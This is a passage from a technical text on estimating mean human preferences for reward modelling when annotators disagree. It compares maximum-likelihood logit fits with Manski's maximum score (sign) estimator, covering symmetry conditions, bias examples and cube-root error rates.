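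The results on real data need another explanation. With ten language models judging conversations from Chatbot Arena, the fit with sensitivities ranks GPT-4 first and the pooled fit ranks it third. The ranking from the fit with sensitivities also correlates more closely with one based on human votes (0.996 against 0.970). Sampling error, uneven sampling of pairs or real disagreement among the judges could each produce such differences. In the fit with sensitivities, GPT-4 leads the next model by only 0.003, while the confidence interval for each score extends about 0.21 either way.

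All these models assume that people agree about what is good. Jin and colleagues allow a user's reliability to be negative and interpret this as a sign that the user is adversarial. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute a negative scale to "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". This interpretation makes sense for questions with a correct answer, such as the two on which Jin and colleagues test their method, the difficulty of English texts and the populations of countries. On a question of taste, the same model treats people who disagree with the majority as unreliable.

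Fitting a separate sensitivity for each person can increase the error. In the population with views on clarity and humour, the two types have the utility vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1), which are 117° apart. Suppose the feature differences are standard normal, each person answers many questions, and the analyst fits one common vector with a positive sensitivity for each person. Fitting the first type's answers well raises the likelihood more than any compromise does, so the common vector converges to the direction of (2, −1) and the estimated sensitivity of everyone in the second type falls to zero. The error is 27°, about twice that of the pooled fit. If the model allows negative sensitivities, the second type's answers count in reverse and the error is even larger.

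An estimated sensitivity near zero can mean either that a judge answers at random or that it consistently prefers something else. Xu and colleagues left one such judge out of a set of estimates because including it made the computation unstable.

### Symmetry around the direction of the mean

Maximum likelihood can also recover the direction of the mean utility vector when people's preferences differ. Aouad and colleagues give a sufficient condition in their Proposition 4. They split each person's deviation from the mean into a part ε∥ along the mean utility vector and a part ε⊥ perpendicular to it. If the feature differences are independent standard normal variables, it is enough that ε⊥ is symmetric given ε∥, meaning that among people with the same ε∥, every value of ε⊥ is as common as its opposite.

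To prove this, start from the weighted mean E[w(β) β] that gives the direction of the estimate. With standard normal features, a person's weight depends only on the length of their utility vector, and

‖β‖² = ‖β̄ + ε∥‖² + ‖ε⊥‖².

Flipping the sign of ε⊥ doesn't change this length, so two people who differ only in that sign have the same weight. Their perpendicular deviations cancel, leaving only a component along β̄.

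Aouad and colleagues implicitly assume that the remainder points the same way as β̄, but their condition doesn't ensure it. In the 70/30 population there is only one feature, so nobody has a perpendicular deviation and the condition holds trivially, yet the estimate points in the opposite direction to the mean. Joint symmetry, which they assume elsewhere in the paper, rules out this reversal because it keeps the error below 90°.

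The two-type population is jointly symmetric but fails the perpendicular condition, because everyone who cares more than average about clarity dislikes jokes. The condition would hold if we added two more types, (2, 1) and (0, −1), and made all four equally common. Half of the people who care about clarity would then like jokes, and so would half of those who don't, with the rest of each group disliking them. The fitted weight on humour would be zero, which is the population's true mean.

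Response noise can also differ between people, as long as it is unrelated to their tastes, because the perpendicular deviations then cancel at each noise level.

### The condition for normally distributed tastes

Econometricians often assume that utility vectors follow a normal distribution with mean β̄ and covariance matrix V. Let the feature differences also be normal, with mean zero and covariance matrix S. Maximum likelihood then recovers the direction of β̄ if V·S·β̄ is proportional to β̄.

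This follows from Proposition 4 after a change of units. Write X = S^(1/2)·Z, where Z is standard normal. A person's utility gap is then Z·β′ with β′ = S^(1/2)·β, so the rescaled tastes have mean S^(1/2)·β̄ and covariance S^(1/2)·V·S^(1/2). For normal variables, the perpendicular part is symmetric given the parallel part exactly when the two are uncorrelated. That happens when multiplying the rescaled mean by the rescaled covariance doesn't turn it:

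S^(1/2)·V·S^(1/2) · S^(1/2)·β̄ = λ · S^(1/2)·β̄.

Cancelling S^(1/2) from the left of both sides gives V·S·β̄ = λ·β̄. Normal tastes are jointly symmetric, so the sign is also right.

The condition is also necessary when tastes are normal. In the rescaled units, each person with deviation ε can be paired with a mirror image with deviation −ε. The one who deviates in the direction of the mean has the longer utility vector and so the smaller weight. If ε⊥ is correlated with ε∥, the people with smaller weights lie mostly to one side of the mean, and the perpendicular deviations no longer cancel.

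Aouad and colleagues consider standard normal features and write that, for normal tastes, their condition essentially requires a diagonal covariance matrix, meaning that people's weights on different features are uncorrelated. But a diagonal matrix is not sufficient. In the earlier example, V is diagonal with entries 1 and 9 and the mean β̄ is (1, 1), so V·β̄ = (1, 9), which points in a different direction from β̄. Numerical integration gives a fitted vector of about (0.51, 0.36), which has an angular error of 9.7° and puts about one pair in eighteen in the wrong order.

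The direction can be right even when V is not diagonal. For example, if β̄ = (1, 1) and both weights have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, then V·β̄ = (9, 9), which points in the same direction as β̄. Deviations along the mean must be uncorrelated with deviations at right angles to it, so V must be block-diagonal once one axis lies along β̄. A V that is diagonal in the original features meets this condition only if all the weights with non-zero means have the same variance. If the features themselves are correlated, even a diagonal V with equal variances usually doesn't give the right direction.

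In practice, maximum likelihood underweights the features that people disagree about. If the features are independent with variance 1, and people's weights on them are independent and normal, each fitted weight is a fraction of the mean weight, and the fraction is smaller for features with more disagreement. In the example, the two fitted weights should be equal, but the second is 71% of the first. This ratio would fall slowly to zero if disagreement about the second feature grew without limit. A reward model could therefore put too little weight on political slant, for instance, just because annotators disagree about it more than about spelling.

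Some analysts guard against a wrong model by reporting Huber–White (or "robust") standard errors. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for maximum likelihood to be consistent in misspecified choice models. He sees little justification for these robust standard errors, because a wrong choice model usually makes the estimate itself inconsistent. They measure uncertainty around the value the estimate converges to, and here that value has the wrong direction.

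### The error when people nearly agree

If taste deviations are small, there is a simple formula for the bias, and tastes don't have to be normal. To first order, a person's weight is w(β̄) · (1 − κ · ε·Sβ̄), so people whose utility gaps exceed the average count slightly less. Multiplying by β̄ + ε and averaging gives an estimate that points along

β̄ − κ · V·S·β̄,

apart from terms that only change its length or that vanish faster. The angular error in radians is then approximately

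κ · ‖(V·S·β̄)⊥‖ / ‖β̄‖,

where ⊥ again marks the part at right angles to β̄. The factor κ depends on the typical size of the mean utility gap. It is close to 0.5 when most pairs are near-ties, 0.30 when the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.15 when they have a standard deviation of 2.

Because V contains squares of the deviations, halving everyone's deviation from the mean cuts the error to about a quarter. For the population with views on clarity and humour, with the original deviations halved, the formula gives an error of 4.3°, and the exact error is about 4°. For the population with variances of 1 and 9, with the standard deviations reduced to 0.2 and 0.6, the formula gives 2.0° and the exact error is 1.7°. At the original standard deviations, it gives 51° when the exact error is 9.7°, so the formula is of no use when people disagree strongly.

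The formula also explains why the fitted weight on humour is positive. If the features are independent with variance 1, that weight is proportional to −κ times the covariance between people's weights on humour and on clarity, and this covariance is negative in this population.

### Shrinkage without a change of direction

*Specification Error in Probit Models* (Yatchew and Griliches, 1985) studies a related bias that affects only the length of the coefficient vector. It arises when an analyst omits a relevant variable that is uncorrelated with the others. The remaining coefficients would still be right on average in linear regression, but they shrink in a probit or logit model because the omitted variable adds to the noise and these models measure every coefficient relative to the noise.

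Cramer retraces the argument. If the original noise has variance σ² and the omitted variable contributes variance τ², each remaining coefficient is multiplied by

σ / √(σ² + τ²).

He then simulated a logit model with two variables that each contributed as much variance as the noise. He generated 100 samples of 3,000 observations and omitted one variable. The formula predicts that the other variable's coefficient shrinks to 0.71 of its true value, but on average it shrank to 0.66. Cramer attributes the extra shrinkage to the shape of the combined noise, which is no longer logistic. When the omitted variable took only two values, the coefficient fell to 0.61 of its true value.

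Only one variable remained, so his simulation could not show an error in direction. With several variables, they would all shrink by the same factor as long as the extra variance τ² is the same for every observation. The difference between this bias and the bias from varying tastes is easiest to see in a probit model with normal tastes and response noise of variance 1, where the choice probability is

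Φ(X·β̄ / √(1 + X·VX)).

If X·VX were the same for every pair, the square root would be a constant, and the estimate would be shorter but still point in the right direction. The direction changes because X·VX is larger for pairs that differ in features people disagree about. The variance of the noise then differs between pairs, which econometricians call heteroscedasticity. Yatchew and Griliches derived an approximation for the bias this causes in a simple case.

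Cramer found that omitting a variable did not change the average effect of the remaining variable on the choice probability, which was 0.129 both before and after. He concludes that the substantive results of a logit analysis are robust, which is fair if the purpose is to predict choices. When tastes vary and features are normally distributed, the pooled fit is accurate in the same sense but still wrong about mean utility.

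Shrinkage can also cause an error of direction when an analyst combines groups of features. Suppose a reward model has separate features for code and for poetry, and every pair compares either two programs or two poems. The fitted weights for code then depend only on answers about code, and those for poetry only on answers about poetry. If people disagree more about poetry, the poetry weights shrink more than the code weights, and the combined vector points the wrong way even if each set of weights has the right direction. A language model trained on this reward with a single temperature would improve its poems less than the mean utility warrants. Cramer similarly notes that coefficients from samples with different amounts of unobserved variation are not directly comparable.

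### Conditions for recovering the direction

The table assumes that people's tastes and noise levels are independent of the pairs they see, and that feature differences average zero.

| Tastes | Feature differences | Response noise | What maximum likelihood recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the vector β̄ | Any, if varied enough | Logistic and equal for everyone | Direction and length |
| Everyone has the vector β̄ | Elliptical | Any choice probability that increases with X·β̄ | Direction |
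| Person i has sᵢ·β̄, with every sᵢ positive | Elliptical | Logistic, with any personal noise levels | Direction |
| Each item has one score that everyone shares, and people differ only in positive sensitivity | No shared features; both items in a pair drawn independently | Logistic, with any personal noise levels | Ranking of the items |
| Jointly symmetric, and ε⊥ symmetric given ε∥ | Standard normal | Logistic, with noise levels unrelated to tastes | Direction |
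| Normal with covariance V, and V·S·β̄ proportional to β̄ | Normal with covariance S | Logistic, with noise levels unrelated to tastes | Direction |
| Small deviations with covariance V | Normal with covariance S | Logistic and equal for everyone | Direction, with an error of about κ · ‖(V·S·β̄)⊥‖ / ‖β̄‖ |
| Jointly symmetric, with no further condition | Standard normal | Logistic and equal for everyone | A direction less than 90° from the mean |
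| No condition | Standard normal | Logistic and equal for everyone | Possibly the opposite direction |

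## The sign estimator and the symmetry it needs

Maximum likelihood gets the direction wrong because the size of a majority depends on both the mean utility gap and how much people disagree about the pair. In the population with mean weights (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 9, one extra unit of either feature is worth the same on average, but an extra unit of the second feature wins a smaller majority because tastes for it vary more. Both majorities still favor the option with the higher mean utility. The sign estimator uses only which option the majority favors, not by how much. It picks the utility function whose predicted winners agree with as many answers as possible. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the direction of the mean utility vector if taste deviations are jointly symmetric.

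### Why the majority is right when tastes are symmetric

Joint symmetry means that any pattern of taste deviations is as common as the same pattern with every sign reversed. With linear utilities, people with the utility vector β̄ + ε are as common as people with the vector β̄ − ε.

Take a pair with a mean utility gap of m. If one person's gap is m + d, their mirror image's gap is m − d. Since σ(m − d) = 1 − σ(d − m), the average probability that these two people pick the first alternative is

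½ · [σ(m + d) + σ(m − d)] = ½ + ½ · [σ(m + d) − σ(d − m)].

The logistic function is increasing, so for every d the last bracket is positive exactly when m + d is larger than d − m, that is, when m is positive. The choice probability averages over all the mirror-image pairs in the population, so it exceeds one half exactly when the mean utility gap is positive. This is Proposition 2 of Aouad and colleagues.

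For example, suppose the mean gap is 0.5 and half the population deviates by +1 and half by −1. The gaps are then 1.5 and −0.5, and 59.8% of answers favour the first alternative. If the deviations are +4.5 and −4.5 instead, the gaps are 5 and −4, and the share falls to 50.6%. The majority favours the first alternative in both populations, but a logistic fit to this one pair would give an estimated gap of 0.02 for the second, which is nearly indifferent.

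### What the estimator maximises

Annotators rarely answer the same question many times, so an analyst usually can't see the majority for each pair. The sign estimator doesn't need to, because it counts agreements over all the pairs at once. With linear utilities, it chooses the vector θ of length one that maximises

A(θ) = the share of answers that favour the alternative with the higher θ-weighted sum of features.

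Aouad and colleagues write this as minimising the loss −E[(2Y − 1) · sign(X·θ)], where Y is 1 if the person picks the first alternative and 0 otherwise. This loss equals 1 − 2A(θ), so any θ that minimises it also maximises A(θ).

Write p(X) for the choice probability of a pair with feature difference X. A vector that predicts the majority's choice for that pair agrees with the larger share of the answers, and a vector that predicts the opposite agrees with the smaller share. Under joint symmetry, β̄ always predicts the majority's choice. The agreement that any other vector θ gives up is therefore

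A(β̄) − A(θ) = E[ |2p(X) − 1| · 1{θ and β̄ predict different winners} ],

where the last factor is 1 for pairs on which the two vectors differ and 0 for all others. The right side can't be negative, so no vector agrees with more answers than β̄ does. The same argument works for general utility functions, where it shows that the mean utility function is a maximiser. Another function can tie with it only by differing from it on pairs that never appear in the data or that split people exactly in half. Aouad and colleagues state the general result as Theorem 1 and the linear one as Corollary 1.

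The direction is unique only if the data contain enough different pairs. Two vectors with different directions predict different choices on a wedge of feature differences that starts at the origin, so a positive density of feature differences in some region around zero is enough. Any θ whose direction differs from that of β̄ then gets some pairs wrong and matches strictly fewer answers.

Discrete features, such as whether an answer refuses a request, can leave the direction undetermined. If there are two features and every pair in the data differs by one unit of exactly one of them, then all vectors with two positive weights, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2), predict the same winners. *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) finds that the sign estimator loses its attractive statistical properties in such cases.

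Because β̄ predicts the majority correctly for every pair, the limit doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, unlike Borda count. In the earlier example, the sampling of a third response decided which of the other two had the higher Borda count. That example had two equally common types, which are always mirror images around their mean, so the sign estimator ranks all three responses correctly whatever the sampling.

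Normally distributed tastes are also jointly symmetric for any covariance matrix, so the sign estimator is correct for every normal mixed logit model. Maximum likelihood is correct only if deviations in the direction of the mean are uncorrelated with deviations perpendicular to it.

### Only near-ties affect the direction

A further comparison shows where the two estimators part. If one turns θ slightly, the predicted winner changes only for pairs that θ considers almost tied, so the answers to those pairs determine where the maximum is. When the feature differences are independent standard normal variables, Stein's lemma gives the condition for the maximum:

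E[w(β⊥) · β⊥] = 0.

Here β⊥ is the part of a person's utility vector perpendicular to θ, and w is the same average slope as before, now computed from β⊥ alone. We can write the condition for maximum likelihood in the same form:

E[w(β) · β⊥] = 0.

Maximum likelihood differs only in basing a person's weight on their whole utility vector. Suppose the two types in a population have utility vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1) for clarity and humour. The mean is (1, 0), and the parts perpendicular to it are −1 and +1. These have the same length, so the sign estimator gives both types a weight of 0.207 and their views on humour cancel. Maximum likelihood gives the first type a weight of only 0.141 because of its strong views on clarity. Those views have no effect on pairs with equal clarity, where the two types are equally certain.

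### Symmetry has to be joint

It isn't enough for people's deviations to be symmetric for each alternative separately. Suppose three types of people are equally common and deviate from the mean utilities of two alternatives as follows.

| | First alternative | Second alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Type B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The deviations for the first alternative are 1, −1 and 0, and those for the second are −1, 0 and 1, so each column is symmetric around zero. The differences are not, because one type leans strongly toward the first alternative and two lean mildly toward the second. If the first alternative has a mean advantage of 0.1, the utility gaps are 2.1, −0.9 and −0.9, and the choice probability is

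(0.891 + 0.289 + 0.289) / 3 = 0.490.

Most answers favour the second alternative, even though the first has the higher mean utility, until the first's mean advantage reaches about 0.16. Adding three mirror-image types, with deviations (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1), would make the population jointly symmetric. At a mean advantage of 0.1, 51.7% of answers would then favour the first alternative.

In their October 2025 preprint, Aouad and colleagues state the symmetry assumption for general utilities separately for each alternative. This population satisfies the assumption as stated, but their proof requires the deviations to be symmetric jointly, across all alternatives. For linear utilities, they do treat the whole deviation vector as symmetric. The lay summary of the ICML paper refers only to "natural conditions".

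Symmetry in each feature's weight is not enough either. If the same numbers are deviations in people's weights on clarity and humour, a histogram of each weight is symmetric. But for a pair in which one answer is a unit clearer and the other a unit funnier, the deviations in the utility gap are again 2, −1 and −1. An analyst who checks symmetry one feature at a time could miss the asymmetry that matters.

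For a finite list of alternatives, the condition can be slightly weaker than full joint symmetry, because only differences in utility between alternatives affect choices. Some people may rate every alternative higher than others do, and the distribution of these shifts need not be symmetric for the result to hold.

### Manski's maximum score

The economist Charles Manski introduced the same estimator in 1975, under the name maximum score, for yes-or-no outcomes that depend on a weighted sum of observed features plus an unobserved term u. *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* (Manski and Thompson, 1985) summarises the theory, which requires u to have a unique median of zero at every value of the features. The distribution of u can otherwise have any shape, and its shape and spread can change with the features.

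In one of Manski and Thompson's simulations, the spread of u grows faster than the weighted sum, so the probability of a "yes" falls from 90% when the sum is 1 to 71% when it is 3 and 55% when it is 5. Maximum score can still find the weights, because the probability is above one half whenever the sum is positive. A logistic fit assumes that the probability rises with the sum, and they find that the fit's bias varies substantially with how the spread depends on the features.

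Preference data fit this framework if u includes everything that separates one answer from the mean. The person picks the first alternative when X·β̄ + u is positive, where

u = X·ε + η

and η is the difference between the response noise for the two alternatives. Suppose tastes are jointly symmetric, and η is symmetric around zero and independent of tastes. Then for every pair, u is as likely to take any value as its opposite, so its median is zero. The logistic form plays no part in this argument. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric, so the noise for each alternative can have any shape. Some pairs can also be harder to judge than others.

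Noise levels can differ between people as long as the differences are unrelated to tastes. More exactly, a person and their mirror image must be equally noisy on average. People with extreme tastes could answer more carefully than moderates, as long as this is equally true at both extremes. Suppose half the population has a utility gap of 2.2 and the other half has a gap of −2. The mean gap is 0.1, and with equal noise the choice probability is 51.0%. If the half with the positive gap answers with twice the usual noise, the probability falls to 43.5%, and the majority chooses the option with the lower mean utility.

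The median of u must also be unique, which is another reason response noise is useful. If the two types with views on clarity and humour answered without noise, the population would split exactly in half on every pair they disagree on, so those pairs would provide no information. Any vector between (2, −1) and (0, 1) would agree with the same share of answers, so the estimated direction could lie anywhere in a 117° range. This doesn't happen with a normal distribution of tastes, because some people are always close to the mean.

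Hoderlein (2008), in *Endogeneity in Semiparametric Binary Random Coefficient Models*, made the connection between symmetric tastes and the median condition explicit. He was studying demand for products whose prices depend on qualities the analyst can't see, which requires extra variables to correct for. His Theorem 1 shows that if people's coefficients are jointly symmetric around their centre, the median condition holds and identifies their mean. So econometricians had the two main parts of the argument for the sign estimator well before anyone applied them to language models: an estimator that needs only a zero median, and a symmetry condition that provides one.

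The 2025 preprint does not cite Manski. But Farias, one of its co-authors, describes the estimator as "a potentially surprising repurposing" of Manski's in the abstract of a talk, *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity* (2026). The work on language models adds the use of mean utility as the target of reward modelling, and new results on how fast the error shrinks.

The two literatures also rely on different kinds of variation in the features. Manski and Thompson's sufficient condition requires at least one feature that can take any value, however large. Manski's *Semiparametric analysis of discrete response* (1985) shows that the direction can fail to be identified if the features are bounded and the median of the outcome variable stays away from zero. In a decision such as whether to take a job, the weighted sum usually includes a constant, and the point of indifference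 may lie far outside the data. Two answers with identical features are always tied, so small feature differences are enough to identify the direction.

### What happens when tastes are skewed

Without symmetry, the sign estimator can converge to the wrong direction. In the 70/30 population, the majority mildly prefers long answers. If differences in length are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a thousand words, a utility function that increases with length matches 52.2% of choices, and one that decreases with length matches the other 47.8%. The sign estimator therefore assigns length a positive utility, as maximum likelihood does, although the mean utility of length is negative. With three summary lengths, the sign estimator also ranks the medium summary first, because it narrowly wins both its comparisons.

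The two methods don't always fail together. If the standard deviation in the 70/30 population is 500 words, the sign estimator correctly favors shorter answers by a very small margin, while maximum likelihood still gives length a positive weight. Maximum likelihood's moment equation multiplies each choice by the difference in length, so the pairs with the largest differences count most. On those pairs, the strong-minded minority is already certain, so its choices can't show how much more it cares.

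The sign estimator can also do worse than maximum likelihood. Suppose everyone gives clarity a weight of 1, while 70% of people give humour a weight of 1 and the other 30% give it −3. The mean utility vector is (1, −0.2), so people dislike humour on average. With standard normal feature differences, maximum likelihood converges to a vector 21° from the mean and the sign estimator to one 29° from it. Both vectors give humour a positive weight. The shared taste for clarity makes the humour-loving majority more certain of its answers, and maximum likelihood gives the majority less weight as a result. This correction is mostly absent on the near-ties that matter for the sign estimator, where a member of the majority counts about twice as much per unit of utility as a member of the minority.

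| Population, with normal feature differences | Jointly symmetric? | Error of maximum likelihood | Error of the sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal types, (2, −1) and (0, 1) | Yes | 13° | 0° |
| Normal tastes, mean (1, 1), variances 1 and 9 | Yes | 9.7° | 0° |
| 70/30 on length, differences of about 500 words | No | 180° | 0° |
| 70/30 on length, differences of about 1,000 words | No | 180° | 180° |
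| Everyone likes clarity, 70/30 on humour | No | 21° | 29° |

Mild skewness does little harm if disagreement is small. With standard normal features, the angular error of the sign estimator in radians is then approximately

¼ · ‖E[‖ε⊥‖² · ε⊥]‖ / ‖β̄‖,

where ε⊥ is the part of a person's taste deviation perpendicular to the mean. The average contains third powers of the deviations, so halving everyone's deviation cuts the error to about an eighth. For maximum likelihood the leading term contains second powers, and it is usually present even when tastes are symmetric.

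Symmetry is also not necessary for the sign estimator to rank alternatives correctly. It does so whenever the majority in every pair favours the alternative with the higher mean utility. In the earlier example where alternatives a, b and c had mean utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, tastes were skewed, but the majority was still right in all three pairs. The sign estimator would rank a first, while maximum likelihood ranks b first.

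Manski and Thompson note that maximum score also works for quantiles other than the median. When the two outcomes have fixed roles, such as accepting or declining a job, it therefore makes sense to correct for skewness by requiring a majority of, say, 55%. But the order of two answers on a screen is arbitrary, and swapping them turns 55% in favour of the first into 45%, so a rule that treats both orders alike has to put its threshold at one half.

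Hoderlein shows that if tastes are skewed but the median condition still holds, the estimator identifies a local average, the mean utility vector among the people whose total utility gap is exactly at the median. An analyst could report this as the preference of a typical person, but it is not the population's mean utility, and it gives little weight to people with unusual and intense preferences.

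### How plausible symmetry is

Joint symmetry can look like a weak requirement because economists so often assume normally distributed tastes, which satisfy it. It also allows any number of groups with any degree of disagreement. Farias calls it "relatively mild". Symmetry is plausible when people's tastes differ for many small, unrelated reasons, or when two camps of equal size want opposite things.

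Joint symmetry is less plausible for minorities' preferences. If 5% of users need answers in plain language and would lose a lot without them, joint symmetry requires another 5% who would lose just as much from plain language. In the college-admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, for every low-income student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant, there would have to be another student whom the information harms by as much as it helps the first. Symmetry also tends to fail for features that everyone values with the same sign but different strength. Nobody wants factual errors, but an error is a nuisance for some people and a disaster for others, such as a nurse checking a dose. The weights people give such features tend to have one long tail. If people differed only in this way and everyone's vector pointed in the same direction, the majority would still be right, but when people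 also disagree about other features, the long tail can make the majority wrong.

The impossibility results also rely on skewed tastes. When Shirali and colleagues dilute a population, they leave a few people with enormous utilities and everybody else indifferent. Assuming joint symmetry rules out such cases and makes the direction identifiable, but it doesn't provide what they originally asked for, a sample size that depends only on the mean utilities. If the mean gap is 0.2 and half the population deviates by +10 and half by −10, the choice probability is 50.0009%. The majority choice is still correct, but it would take about 12 billion answers for the expected share to be two standard errors from a half.

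### Testing symmetry with pooled choices

An analyst cannot test joint symmetry with data from one pair, because a population whose members all have the same utilities is jointly symmetric and can produce any choice probability. With many pairs, the analyst can check some consequences of joint symmetry.

Under symmetry, the majority should never change sides as a feature difference grows in a fixed direction, because lengthening the difference doesn't change the sign of the mean gap, X·β̄. The 70/30 population fails this check because its majority changes sides at about 693 words. Symmetry also implies that the feature differences of pairs that split people evenly all lie on a single plane through the origin, and that the sign estimator should converge to the same direction however the analyst reweights the pairs. In the 70/30 population, giving more weight to pairs with small differences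 reverses the estimate.

These checks can reject symmetry but can't confirm it. Suppose half of a population is indifferent to everything and the other half has the utility vector 2β̄. These tastes are symmetric around β̄. Now replace the indifferent half with equal numbers of people with vectors b and −b, where b points in an unrelated direction. The mean and every pairwise choice probability stay the same, but the population is no longer symmetric.

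That limit on testing is harmless if everyone has the same response noise, because the majority for a sufficiently small feature difference then follows the mean, as the slope argument showed. So if a single vector θ predicts the majority correctly for every pair, including arbitrarily small differences, θ must point along β̄ even when tastes aren't symmetric. In practice, near-ties give the weakest signal. A dataset made up mostly of large differences might pass every feasible check even though the majority reverses at small differences, where there are too few answers to detect it.

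Another approach is to estimate the shape of the whole distribution of tastes. Fox and colleagues proved that choices among three or more alternatives identify this distribution in principle. For yes-or-no choices, *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients* (1998) proves identification under the same half-sphere condition that Gautier and Kitamura use, but only for taste vectors rescaled to length one. The distribution of rescaled vectors can't show whether a majority with mild preferences opposes a minority with strong ones.

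### Majority rule under joint symmetry

If the majority always favours the alternative with the higher mean utility, majority preference is transitive. When most answers favour a over b and most favour b over c, most must also favour a over c. The alternative with the highest mean utility is then a Condorcet winner, so the usual conflict between voting and averaging does not arise.

Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, gives a more general version of this idea for populations without response noise. He assumes that if two people both prefer a to b, so does anyone whose tastes lie between theirs. Linear utilities satisfy this condition, because any average of two utility vectors that favour a also favours a. If the space of tastes also has a point where every plane through it divides the population in half, the majority has the same preferences as a person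 at that point. Joint symmetry puts this point at β̄. With several features and no symmetry, there is usually no such point, because a plane can be tilted to leave more people on one side.

Majority preference can then go in circles. This happens if types A, B and C are also offered a third alternative, for which their utilities deviate from the mean by 0, 1 and −1, and the three alternatives have mean utilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0. The third alternative beats the second in 51.9% of answers, the second beats the first in 51.9%, and the first beats the third in 54.4%. The deviations are still symmetric for each alternative separately. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so the sign estimator chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest answers, a method voting theorists call the Kemeny rule. If all pairs are equally common, two rankings tie, and neither is correct. Which of the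 two wins then depends on which pairs people see more often.

The connection with voting explains why Farias says the sign estimator recovers Nash learning from human feedback. Without a KL constraint, Nash learning puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner if there is one. Under joint symmetry, that winner is the alternative with the highest mean utility, which the sign estimator also ranks first.

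With a KL penalty, the two methods can produce different policies even if everybody has the same tastes. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 5 to everyone and the reference model produces them equally often. Under the policy trained on a reward model with the right direction, the log-odds of the best answer against the middle one are four times the log-odds of the middle one against the worst. Nash learning uses choice probabilities, which level off as the utility gap grows, so under a strong penalty the same ratio is only about 2.6.

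## Sample size, computation and measured performance of the sign estimator

With unlimited data and jointly symmetric tastes, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the mean exactly. But its sampling error shrinks more slowly than maximum likelihood's, so it can do worse with the amounts of data that developers collect. It is also harder to compute.

### Why the error shrinks with the cube root of the data

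If a vector differs from the mean utility vector by a small angle α, the two predict different winners only for pairs that lie between their dividing planes. The share of such pairs is proportional to α. These pairs are nearly tied in mean utility, so the majorities on them are narrow, and the average margin is also proportional to α. The expected loss of agreement is the share times the average margin, so it grows with α².

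Chance works differently. Only the answers in the wedge, about nα of them, can favour one vector over the other. By luck alone, one side will lead by about √(nα) answers, which is √(α/n) as a share of the whole dataset. With d features the vector can turn in d − 1 directions, and the estimator picks whichever turn fits the noise best, so the fluctuation rises to about √(α·d/n). The data can rule out a wrong direction only if the expected loss exceeds this fluctuation. The two are equal when

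α² = √(α · d/n), which gives α = (d/n)^(1/3).

Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

Distinguishing the mean vector from a nearby one can take hundreds of thousands of answers. In the population with views on clarity and humour, the two types have the vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1). If feature differences are standard normal, a vector 5.7° from the mean picks the option with lower mean utility in 3.2% of pairs, but it matches people's answers only about 0.06 percentage points less often than the mean does. That difference reaches two standard errors after nearly 400,000 answers, or about three million if the angle is halved.

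The exponent of one third depends on how people answer near a tie. If the majority's margin grows with the utility gap raised to the power γ, the expected loss grows with α^(1+γ), and the same balancing gives an error that scales as (d/n)^(1/(1+2γ)). The logistic model implies γ = 1. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) runs simulations for γ = 1/2, 1 and 2, where the exponents are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. If annotators pay so little attention to small differences that the margin grows only with the square of the gap (γ = 2), halving the error takes 32 times as many answers.

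### The distribution of the error

In *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990), Kim and Pollard proved a general theorem about estimators of this kind, including maximum score. They showed that the error multiplied by n^(1/3) converges to a fixed, non-normal distribution as the sample size n grows. With two features, the measured agreement near the true direction looks like a random walk minus a parabola, and the estimate is the angle at which this curve is highest.

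For the population with views on clarity and humour, this limit gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 135°/∛n. The next table compares the sign estimator with maximum likelihood, which here has a bias of 13° that does not shrink as n grows, plus a sampling error of roughly 188°/√n. The figures for small samples are rough because the limit theory applies to small angles.

| Answers | Typical error of the sign estimator | Typical error of maximum likelihood |
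|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20° | 17° |
| 1,000 | 13.5° | 14.3° |
| 10,000 | 6.3° | 13.1° |
| 100,000 | 2.9° | 13.0° |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3° | 13.0° |

The sign estimator overtakes maximum likelihood at about 800 answers.

The estimate's unusual limit distribution makes its error bars hard to compute. Analysts often compute error bars with the bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the data. Manski and Thompson recommended the bootstrap for maximum score, but *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions* (2019) reports that Abrevaya and Huang later proved it inconsistent for that estimator. The survey *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) lists several modified versions that work. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) avoids the limit distribution by using a test that is valid at any sample size.

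The results above assume independent answers. In preference datasets, one person usually answers several questions, and several people may answer the same one. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) finds that, with such data, the estimator can have a normal limit because influences shared by many answers dominate the error. The cube-root limit returns when the effect of these shared influences on the score vanishes.

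### What the finite-sample theorem adds

Kim and Pollard hold the number of features fixed and let n grow, so their theorem does not specify how many answers a given accuracy requires. Theorem 2 of Aouad and colleagues bounds the angular error at finite n. Besides joint symmetry, it makes an assumption about the pairs and one about people:

- Feature differences have a bounded density and a bounded length, and their density stays above some positive minimum within a distance r of the origin.
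- In every direction, at least a fixed share ρ of people deviate from the mean by no more than ‖β̄‖/(2√2), or about 35% of the length of the mean utility vector.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the angular error for every n ≥ n₀ is at most

(K/C₀)^(2/3) · ((d − 1 + log(log(n)/δ)) / n)^(1/3) + √(log(log(n)/δ) / n).

The constant C₀ measures how sharply the expected loss rises with the angle, and K measures the size of the fluctuations. The proof makes the balancing argument rigorous by showing that the expected loss is at least C₀α² and then bounding the fluctuation over all vectors within the angle α.

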